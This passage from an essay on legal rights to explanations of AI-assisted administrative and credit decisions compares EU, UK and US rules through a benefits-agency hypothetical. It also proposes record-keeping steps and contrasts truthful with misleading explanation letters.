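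*Unequal Uncertainty* (2025) explains that the British right to information about "the logic involved" now covers only significant, solely automated decisions. It also notes critics' concern that the new rules encourage token human involvement. An agency that adds a human reviewer avoids both the required safeguards and the duty to explain the system's logic. Huq confirms that the safeguards do not apply if there is meaningful human involvement, even if AI materially influenced the outcome.

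### Explaining the logic of an automated decision

When a decision does count as automated, the next dispute is usually about how much the organisation must reveal. In Austria, a mobile phone company refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria had found her not creditworthy enough. She asked how the agency had reached that result. In February 2025, the Court of Justice ruled in case C-203/22 that the agency had to explain "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data.

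A complex formula or a description of every step in the calculation would not satisfy this duty, because she could not be expected to understand it. The Court suggested that telling her how far different personal data would have led to a different result might be enough. If the agency claimed that an explanation would reveal trade secrets, it had to show the information to the data protection authority or a court, which would weigh both sides' interests. National law could not automatically rule out access whenever a trade secret was at stake.

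Suppose an agency in an EU country lets its system refuse housing claims without an officer's involvement. The man earns £1,300 a month and the limit is £1,700. The agency could explain that the system counted his regular deposits of £600 as income, which brought his total to £1,900, and that deposits of up to £400 would not have put him over the limit. He could then reply that the deposits were repayments of a loan. He could not have given that reply if the agency had sent him only the system's weights.

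The words "actually applied" also mean that the explanation must be faithful. If the system refused him because of his postcode, an explanation about deposits would not meet this requirement, even if it were clear and described his bank statements accurately.

Companies do not always explain their decisions promptly, even after losing in court. Fountain Court (2023) reports that the Amsterdam Court of Appeal had also rejected Uber's trade secrets defence, because withholding the information was disproportionate to the effects of unexplained dismissals. Six months later, a Dutch court found that Uber had still not given two drivers the information it owed them. *Uber ordered to pay €584,000 in penalties*, by the drivers' union ADCU, reports that the penalty was to grow by €4,000 for each further day of delay.

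### Article 86 of the AI Act

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act is meant for decisions in which a human may have taken part. It applies when an organisation takes a decision "on the basis of the output" of certain high-risk AI systems, and the decision significantly affects someone in a way that they consider harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. That person can ask the organisation for a clear and meaningful explanation of the AI system's role in the decision-making procedure and the main elements of the decision.

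Article 86 covers the systems listed in Annex III of the Act, except those for critical infrastructure. The list includes systems that assess eligibility for essential public benefits, rate people's creditworthiness or screen job applicants. A system that only does narrow preparatory work can fall outside the high-risk category, but not if it profiles people, as the benefits system does. Article 86 also does not apply where other EU law already provides the same right, so it would mainly matter for decisions that Article 22 of the GDPR does not cover.

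If the benefits agency were in an EU country, its explanation under endorsement might say that the system read the file, recommended refusal because of the deposits and drafted the letter. It might add that an officer then checked the deposits against the bank statements. The main elements would be the deposits, the agency's view that they were income, and the limit. The man would learn about the system's role, which the one-sentence letter left out.

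Whether the right covers endorsement is less certain. The officer's own reason was the deposits, not the output, and a recital in the Act's preamble describes the right as applying where a decision is based "mainly" on the output. An agency could argue that a decision the officer checked against the evidence is not based mainly on the output. A court might well read the article more broadly, since the right to learn about the system's "role" would be of little use if it applied only when that role was overwhelming.

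The start date of Article 86 is also open to argument. Under the Act as passed in 2024, the article applies from 2 August 2026. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing the chapter that classifies high-risk systems, until December 2027 at the latest for those in Annex III. Article 86 is in a different chapter, and the proposal did not change its date. But an organisation could argue that no system counts as high-risk until the classification rules apply, and a claimant could answer that Article 86 refers directly to the list in Annex III. Anyone who wants to rely on the article before December 2027 should check the current timetable first. The separate duty to tell people that a high-risk system helped to decide about them is in the chapter the Commission wanted to postpone, so some people may have a right to an explanation without knowing that such a system was involved.

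### The American rule for combined systems

American lenders have for much longer had to explain decisions made partly by a score and partly by a person. Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, requires them to give specific reasons for refusing credit. *Comment for 1002.9*, part of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's official commentary, still requires that when a lender combines a score with a person's judgment, the reasons come from the component the applicant failed. If the score is borderline and a person then refuses the application, the reasons must come from both the score and the person's judgment.

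In a hypothetical example, a lender's system automatically refuses car loans to applicants who score below 600. Scores of 700 or more pass, and scores in between are borderline. A loan officer reviews every application the system has not refused.

| Applicant's score | What happens | Reasons the lender must give |
|---|---|---|
| 560 | The system refuses her | Factors in the score, such as the age of the car and her recent credit applications |
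| 730 | She passes, but the officer refuses her because her income is irregular | Irregular income only, even if the score also took income into account |
| 650 | The officer reviews the borderline application and refuses it because her income is irregular | Factors that lowered her score, and irregular income |

The same approach applies if the human assessment comes first. The commentary does not require a specific number of reasons, but advises that more than four in total are unlikely to help. The lender also does not have to explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant, so it can write "length of residence" without saying that she had moved too recently.

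The commentary is stricter about accuracy. The reasons must describe the factors "actually considered or scored", and the lender may not leave out a principal reason, even if its connection to creditworthiness is unclear. When a person makes the decision, the reasons must relate to what that person actually reviewed in the applicant's record. A lender would therefore break the rule if it used a second program to search the record for respectable reasons that had not affected the score.

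But the rule is written for components that each reach their own result, so that the lender can tell which one the applicant failed. It has no category for a system that recommends refusal in every difficult case and leaves the decision to a reviewer who has already seen the recommendation. If she checks the system's reason and accepts it, the borderline rule seems the closest fit. If she accepts the recommendation without checking it, she has reviewed nothing in the applicant's record, so the letter can't list anything she reviewed. It would make more sense for the letter to say that the applicant failed the system's component and to list the factors the system scored.

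### The five versions under these rules

The following table shows how each rule would apply if the benefits agency were subject to it. For Regulation B, the man is instead applying for a loan with an income requirement. Most entries are predictions, since no court has decided these cases.

| Version | EU rules on automated decisions | UK rules on automated decisions | Article 86 | Regulation B |
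|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent agreement | Do not apply | Do not apply | Probably does not apply | Deposits |
| Endorsement | Probably do not apply | Do not apply | Probably applies | Deposits |
| Deference | Apply if officers generally defer; otherwise arguable | Arguable | Applies if the GDPR gives no explanation | Deposits, as a factor the system scored |
| Unread approval | Apply | Apply | Adds little to the GDPR | Deposits, as a factor the system scored |
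| Misled approval | Probably do not apply | Probably do not apply | Applies, but may not reveal the postcode | Postcode and deposits |

Most of these rules don't cover independent agreement, but the man loses little because the system did not affect the result. Endorsement leaves a small gap in Britain. The man has no specific right to learn what the system did, but the reason in his letter is true of both the officer and the system. Deference could leave a larger gap. If a tribunal accepts that trusting a system's record is meaningful involvement, he would have no right to an explanation of the system's logic, even though nobody at the agency had thought about his deposits.

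Misled approval is the most serious gap. The officer's careful check makes her involvement meaningful, so the refusal probably falls outside the British and EU rules on automated decisions. The applicant would have a better chance of learning about the postcode if she had approved the refusal without reading his file, because the agency would then owe him an account of how the system really worked.

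In the EU, he could rely on SCHUFA and argue that the system's recommendation had the determining role among people over the limit, since those across the river received the benefit. But he would have to know about the postcode to make that argument, and he needs the explanation to learn about it. He might get the recommendation and its stated reason by asking for a copy of his personal data, but both would point to the deposits. Under Article 86, the agency might describe the system's role honestly and still name only the deposits as the main element, because it did not know about the postcode either. In Britain, he might have to argue under *Tameside* that the agency should have inquired into its system.

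German law dealt with part of this problem. A provision quoted in the SCHUFA judgment covered scores used to decide whether to enter into a contract with someone. A company could not calculate such a score from address data alone, and if it used any address data, it had to tell the person beforehand. The German court doubted whether the provision was compatible with the GDPR, and the provision would not have covered a welfare benefit. But if a similar rule applied to public agencies, the man would know to ask about his address before anyone had refused him.

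Regulation B avoids the gap in another way, by requiring a lender to give accurate reasons however much a human contributed to the decision. The applicant does not first have to show that the officer's involvement was a formality. A lender that has never tested whether postcodes influence its system might send the wrong reasons in good faith, but the letter would still not meet the commentary's standard.

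## How to construct the explanation

Regulation B requires a lender to name the factors that counted against an applicant, but not to say who weighed them or what the officer checked. Most other rules leave the writer even more freedom. The benefits agency has to know what the man's letter is for before it can decide what to include.

### What an explanation is for

*Lost in Translation* (Wasserman Rozen, Gilad-Bachrach and Elkin-Koren, 2023) sorts the legal purposes of giving reasons by who benefits. Giving reasons respects the affected person's ability to think for himself and helps him decide whether an appeal is worthwhile. Having to give reasons makes the decision-maker more careful, because an unsound decision is hard to justify in writing. Giving reasons also strengthens the authority of the whole system, since people accept its decisions more readily and can see how to act in future.

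The agency's explanation has three uses, and each requires different content. The man needs a fact he can dispute, such as the deposits, and the rule it falls under, but not the software's version number.

A tribunal or an auditor needs the system's version number, its inputs and a log of what the officer opened. *Procedural Justice and Judicial AI* (Metikoš and van Domselaar, 2025) distinguishes general explanations, which cover how a system usually works and how its developers tested it, from specific ones, which cover a single output. An auditor wants both. A general explanation might help the man argue that the agency should not use the system at all, but it would barely help him contest his own refusal.

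If the explanation is meant to make the officer decide more carefully, who writes it and when matters more than what it contains. If she has to write down why the deposits are income before she refuses the claim, she may check whether they came from somewhere else and find the loan letter. If the software writes the same sentence for her, the man learns just as much, but she hasn't had to think through the reason. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (2026) argues that agencies could use AI to replace boilerplate denial letters with individual explanations, at much lower cost than having a person write them. That would help claimants, but part of the saving would come from officers spending less time thinking about each claim.

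No single document does all of this well. A sensible agency would send the man a short letter, keep a fuller record that he and any reviewer can ask for, and have the officer write at least one sentence herself.

### Why this outcome and not another

A short letter has to leave out nearly all the causes of the refusal. Tim Miller's survey of philosophy and psychology, *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017), suggests how to choose which ones to include. People who ask "why?" usually want to know why one thing happened instead of something else they expected. Miller, following the philosopher Peter Lipton, calls what happened the fact and the alternative the foil. Suppose someone asks why Elizabeth opened the door. "Because she was hot" is a good answer if the foil is leaving the door closed, but a poor one if the foil is turning on the air conditioning, because being hot is a reason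 to do that too.

Miller's *Contrastive Explanation* (2018) quotes Lipton's test for a good answer, the Difference Condition. To explain why P happened rather than Q, one must cite a cause of P that has no counterpart in the history of not-Q. In the first four versions of the benefits case, the deposits pass this test when the man asks why the agency refused his claim instead of granting it.

The man could also ask why the agency refused him but paid his neighbour across the river. Under misled approval, the postcode can explain the difference but the deposits cannot, because the neighbour has the same deposits and they appear in both histories. The man is unlikely to know about his neighbour's deposits, but an auditor can make the comparison for him by changing the address in his file and running it again.

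A third question is why the officer did not depart from the recommendation.

| Version | Why did the agency refuse the claim instead of granting it? | Why did the officer not depart from the recommendation? |
|---|---|---|
| Independent agreement | Deposits | She had already reached the same result |
| Endorsement | Deposits | She checked the system's reason and accepted it |
| Deference | Deposits, through the recommendation | She thought the system was usually right |
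| Unread approval | Deposits, through the recommendation | She never considered whether to |
| Misled approval | Postcode, which produced the recommendation, and deposits, which got it past her check | The stated reason was true and seemed sufficient |

The deposits are at least part of the answer to the first question in all five versions, so the agency could send the man the same one-sentence letter in any of them. If it wants him to know which version happened in his case, it also has to answer the second question.

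One can give a complete contrastive answer without knowing all the causes of an event, as *Explainable AI* (2017) notes, again following Lipton. Miller imagines software that sorts pictures of arthropods. Six legs are enough to explain why it labelled a picture "beetle" instead of "spider", even though six legs alone don't make an animal a beetle. An agency can likewise answer the man without understanding everything in its model.

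The agency could pick the foil that suits it. Under misled approval, it could truthfully explain why the man did worse than someone on his own street with no deposits, without ever mentioning the other side of the river. It should therefore start with the comparison he most likely has in mind, getting his benefit, and let him ask about others.

The explanation should also name every ground that would have been enough on its own for a refusal. If the applicant's wages alone put him over the limit, a letter that mentioned only the deposits could lead him to prove they were a loan when the refusal would stand anyway.

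### What to record and what to write

The agency can answer these questions only if it has kept the evidence, so the work begins before the decision.

1. Where possible, the officer records her own view before she sees the recommendation.
2. The agency preserves the recommendation, the system's inputs and the version of the software.
3. The officer records what she read, checked and changed.
4. The agency gives as her basis only what the record supports.
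5. It reports the system's part separately.
6. It marks what it does not know.

An officer who records no early view can hardly prove that they agreed with the AI independently. Recording one also guards against the officer putting in less effort as systems improve. *Accuracy is not all you need! The Reasons to Require AI Explainability* (Buijsman, 2026) describes a study in which 181 professional recruiters assessed 44 candidates with help from an AI. Recruiters whose AI was 85% accurate did worse than those whose AI was 75% accurate, because they put in less effort.

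But people who record their own answer first may then ignore good advice. In another experiment that Buijsman discusses, participants judged whether hotel reviews were deceptive, then saw the answer of an AI that was 86% accurate and could change their minds. When they disagreed with the AI, they kept their first answer 72% of the time. Their final answers were 53.9% correct, compared with 55.5% for people who had no AI. The experiment did not test whether recording a first answer made participants more stubborn, so it suggests this risk without measuring it.

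The time required is easier to estimate. If forming a first view takes eight minutes per file, forty files take more than five hours. An agency that cannot spare that time could require a first view on a random tenth of files and on every file that calls for real discretion, such as deciding whether illness excused a late claim.

If the agency preserves the inputs and the version of the system it used, someone can later test what produced the recommendation. The agency should keep everything that could have affected the output, including the instructions given to a language model and any threshold that turned a score into "refuse". This requires storing sensitive data for longer and may make it harder to negotiate with the supplier. Metikoš and van Domselaar point out that developers have relied on trade secrets to resist explaining their systems, and that those asked to give up this protection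 might charge more or refuse the work. The contract should at least ensure that the old version remains available until the time for appeals has passed.

The officer's record of her checks makes it possible to tell whether she endorsed the AI system's recommendation or deferred to it. The record can be short: "Deposits on pages 3 to 7 of the statements. No explanation in file." Software can log which documents she opened, but she may open a document without reading it, and officers who know about the log may click through every page. Detailed logging is also a form of surveillance. A sentence in her own words is harder to fake than a ticked box, though it too can become a stock phrase over time.

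The most demanding rule is to claim no more about the officer's basis for a decision than the record supports. This applies both to claims that she deferred to the AI and to claims that she considered the case herself. According to UA.News' *Cagliari court upholds ruling with AI dialogue fragment*, a judge in Oristano, Sardinia, left part of a chatbot's reply in a civil ruling. The Court of Appeal in Cagliari upheld the ruling because a trace of a chatbot does not prove that the judge had delegated the decision to it. The company that lost has appealed to Italy's Supreme Court. By the same reasoning, a signature does not prove that an officer considered a case. If she never opened the bank statements, according to the log, the agency can't write that she checked them. Following this rule will make some letters embarrassing and easy to challenge, and the agency will have to take some decisions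 again.

The Irish High Court already requires something like a separate report of the system's part. Mondaq's *What The High Court’s New AI Guidance Means For Irish Tax Appeals* explains that, since 1 September 2026, an expert witness's report must reflect the expert's own opinion and reasoning, and an expert who has used generative AI must disclose the nature and extent of that use. In the benefits letter, one sentence can give the officer's reason and another the system's. The agency has to pay for tests to make sure the sentence about the system is accurate. Without those tests, the sentence may mislead a claimant into wasting an appeal on a factor that barely mattered.

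The explanation should state what is unknown, because readers may otherwise assume that anything it omits was checked and found to be fine. If nobody has tested whether addresses affect the recommendations, the man should be able to find that out. But a list of everything the agency has never tested would be too long to be useful, so the explanation should include only the unknowns that could plausibly have changed the result or given him grounds to complain.

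Whether all this is worth the effort depends partly on what one thinks a fair procedure is for. Metikoš and van Domselaar contrast Richard Posner's view, which tries to minimise the combined cost of mistakes and of preventing them, with Ronald Dworkin's, on which people have a right to a correct decision even if society loses by it. Posner's view would allow less detailed explanations for small claims, but the losses from many small claims add up. Suppose an agency refuses 10,000 claims a year, 300 of them wrongly, and fuller explanations take six minutes each. If they lead to the correction of 100 refusals that would otherwise have stood, each correction takes ten hours of staff time. On either view, that seems justified when someone would otherwise lose his housing benefit.

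### Model explanations for the five versions

Suppose every letter begins: "Your wages are £1,300 a month. Your bank statements also show undeclared deposits of £600 a month. If these are income, your total is £1,900, which is over the limit of £1,700." Every letter ends by inviting the man to send evidence if the deposits were not income. The truthful and misleading letters therefore give the same justifying reasons and differ only in the middle.

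| Version | Truthful | Misleading |
|---|---|---|
| Independent agreement | "An officer found the deposits and decided to refuse your claim before she saw our AI system's recommendation, which was the same." | "Our AI system found the deposits and recommended refusal, and an officer confirmed this." |
| Endorsement | "Our AI system recommended refusal because of the deposits. An officer checked them against your bank statements, found no other explanation for them, and refused your claim for that reason." | "An officer and our AI system examined your claim independently and reached the same conclusion." |
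| Deference | "Our AI system recommended refusal because of the deposits. The officer did not examine your bank statements. She accepted the recommendation because senior staff had rechecked 100 earlier ones and agreed with 97." | "An officer considered the deposits and concluded that they were income." |
| Unread approval | "Our AI system recommended refusal because of the deposits. An officer approved this along with 39 other recommendations, without opening your file. We will now decide your claim again." | "An officer reviewed the recommendation and approved it." |
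| Misled approval | "An officer checked the deposits and refused your claim because of them. We have since found that our AI system recommended refusal because of your postcode. If you had lived across the river, it would have recommended granting your claim. We are investigating." | "Our AI system recommended refusal because of the deposits, and an officer checked them and agreed." |

In a case of independent agreement, the misleading letter overstates the software's role, and the man might spend his appeal attacking a system that made no difference. In a case of endorsement, the word "independently" falsely implies a second opinion.

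The truthful letters state what the system responded to, so the agency can write them only after testing it. Until then, the truthful letter is the same for endorsement and misled approval: "Our AI system recommended refusal and gave the deposits as its reason. An officer checked them and refused your claim because of them. We have not tested whether your address affected the recommendation." Neither the officer nor the agency knows about the postcode at that point, but the man knows from the letter to ask about his address.

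If an officer approved a refusal without reading the file, a truthful letter would have to say so, and few agencies would want to send it. It's better to hold back any refusal until someone has opened the file. If the letter has already gone out, the officer should decide the claim afresh rather than supply reasons for a decision she made without any.

### How to explain deference

The deference letter needs the most care. A letter that cites only the deposits implies that the officer considered them, while one that cites only the system's track record tells the man why she trusted the software but not why it recommended refusal. Miller's survey found that people are dissatisfied with statistical explanations unless they also include a cause. A man who learns only that the system agrees with senior staff 97% of the time isn't given a reason for the refusal that he could dispute.

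So the letter must state both the reliance and the deposits, separately. If the deposits were a loan repayment, the man is entitled to his benefit no matter how good the record is.

The evidence for the record also has to be relevant to his case. Even if senior staff chose the 100 files at random, 97 agreements are compatible with a true rate of anything from about 91% to 99%. The rate can also be lower for refusals than it is overall. Suppose 80 of the rechecked recommendations were to grant and 20 were to refuse, and all three disagreements were over refusals. Senior staff would then have agreed with 17 out of 20 refusals, or 85%, and the agency should give the man that figure. It should also keep on file who did the recheck, when, and on which version of the system, so that he can ask whether it covered people with unexplained deposits.

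Deferring to a reliable system is sometimes the best policy, and an agency that believes this should be willing to defend it openly, even if an officer dislikes how this letter sounds. If the agency would be ashamed to send the letter, it probably has doubts about the policy.

### Whether a good justification is enough

Babic and colleagues would object that most of this is unnecessary, because a man who gets a sound justification is owed nothing more. They are right that the justification comes first. The letters open with the deposits because, if the deposits are income, the man is not entitled to the benefit, whatever the officer was thinking.

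But some of Babic and colleagues' own reasons for requiring justifications call for more. They suggest that having to justify a decision checks the decider's power, gives her a moment to "stop and think", and shows respect for the person affected. They note that justifications can also placate people, but reject this as a good reason for having them. A justification that software writes after the fact gives the officer no moment to think, even if, as they answer, it still gives one to society. They also concede in a footnote that a justification is worse to the extent that its narrative misleads. By that standard, the misleading letters are worse than the truthful ones, even though the deposits support the refusal equally well in both.

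Babic and colleagues imagine an algorithm for allocating organs that is simple, transparent and fair, except that it reduces a patient's chances by a tenth if he drives a red sports car. People who understood the algorithm would trust it less, which Babic and colleagues take to show that understanding is not enough for trust. But the example can also be used against them, because it shows that understanding an algorithm can expose a flaw that a justification leaves out. A patient low in the queue could receive an excellent justification based on his age and health, and never learn that his car had counted against him.

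Buijsman gives another reason to explain how a decision was made. Someone may accept every fact in the file and still dispute the reasoning, but they need to know the reasoning to do so.

### Explaining decisions when the system is opaque

Another objection is that nobody can carry out the procedure, because nobody can explain the output of a large neural network. Tools such as LIME can produce plausible but contradictory explanations of the same output. One response is to use only models simple enough to read. Metikoš and van Domselaar report that these are sometimes as accurate as opaque ones, for instance in predicting reoffending, but requiring them could rule out language models.

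Buijsman responds that people need an explanation of the decision, not of the system, and that an agency can arrange the work so that the decision does not rest on an opaque output. His example is software that helps doctors diagnose sepsis by suggesting hypotheses and further tests that would reduce the uncertainty, without making a diagnosis. The doctor makes the diagnosis from the test results and can explain it without mentioning the software.

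His other example is closer to the benefits office. A health insurer's system scores each claim and automatically pays those with high scores. The rest go to an employee, who assesses them without help from AI. Every refusal therefore comes from a person who can explain it. Buijsman thinks the automatic approvals need no such explanation, because nobody will contest them.

This is a good design for preventing deference and unread approval, but it would not solve the postcode problem. Suppose the benefits agency adopts it, and its system gives higher scores to people across the river. The neighbour with £600 deposits gets paid automatically, while the man's claim goes to an officer who finds the deposits and refuses it. Her complete and sincere explanation covers why he was refused the benefit, but not why his neighbour received it. The agency would need to check a sample of its approvals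 as well as its refusals.

The procedure also requires less of an opaque system than the objection implies, because changing one fact in a file and rerunning the model on it works even when nobody can interpret the model's internal workings.

### Explanations and unearned trust

Explanations may also make people trust decisions that do not deserve trust. Researchers from University College Dublin and Trinity College Dublin asked 859 UK adults to imagine losing a court case in which AI had helped the judge. One group was told how the AI worked, another was told how it had reached its recommendation, and a third received no explanation. ResponseSource's *People trust unfavourable AI-assisted court decisions*, a November 2026 press release, gives these averages on seven-point scales.

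| Measure | No explanation | With an explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence that the process was reliable | 2.82 | 4.22 |
| Emotional trust in the process | 2.72 | 3.60 |
| Intention to appeal | 5.26 | 4.46 (how the AI works); 4.33 (how it reached this result) |

Feeling respected accounted for 61% to 72% of the link between explanations and trust. This is less clearly good news for courts than the press release suggests, because participants could not check whether the explanation was accurate or the imagined ruling correct. A fluent false explanation might have raised trust just as much. For the man whose recommendation depended on his postcode, a letter that makes him less likely to appeal does harm. Even with an explanation, emotional trust stayed below the middle of the scale, and people were still more inclined to appeal than not.

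Other experiments had similar results. *Having Your Day in Robot Court* (Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia) found that people consider AI judges less fair than human ones, but that the gap narrows if the AI holds a hearing or gives decisions that are easier to interpret. *AI and Collective Decisions* (Fulay, 2026) tested an interactive display that showed predicted support for policies alongside other people's experiences. Among 181 participants, the display increased trust and perceived legitimacy even though every decision went against their wishes. Wasserman Rozen and colleagues argue that this effect is dangerous because automated explanations are very good at strengthening a system's authority but serve the other purposes of giving reasons poorly, so whoever runs the system can use them to manipulate people.

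The evidence also has a large gap. Nuffield Foundation's *AI and justice* (2026) found no study of how AI-assisted processes in UK justice settings had affected the people whose cases went through them. People may act differently when they actually lose their rent money than when they imagine losing a case.

This is a reason to stop using trust to measure whether explanations succeed, but not a reason to withhold them, since people who get none can't tell good decisions from bad ones either. Suppose an agency refuses 1,000 claims, 100 of them wrongly, and 300 people appeal, including 60 of those it wrongly refused. It tries two new letters, and each reduces appeals to 200. With the first letter, 40 of the appeals come from people it wrongly refused. With the second, 80 do. A survey might find that claimants trust the agency equally after either letter, but only the second has helped more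 of the people it wrongly refused to appeal. An agency could run this comparison on real claims by sending the two letters at random and having senior staff recheck a sample of the refusals, including those that nobody appealed.
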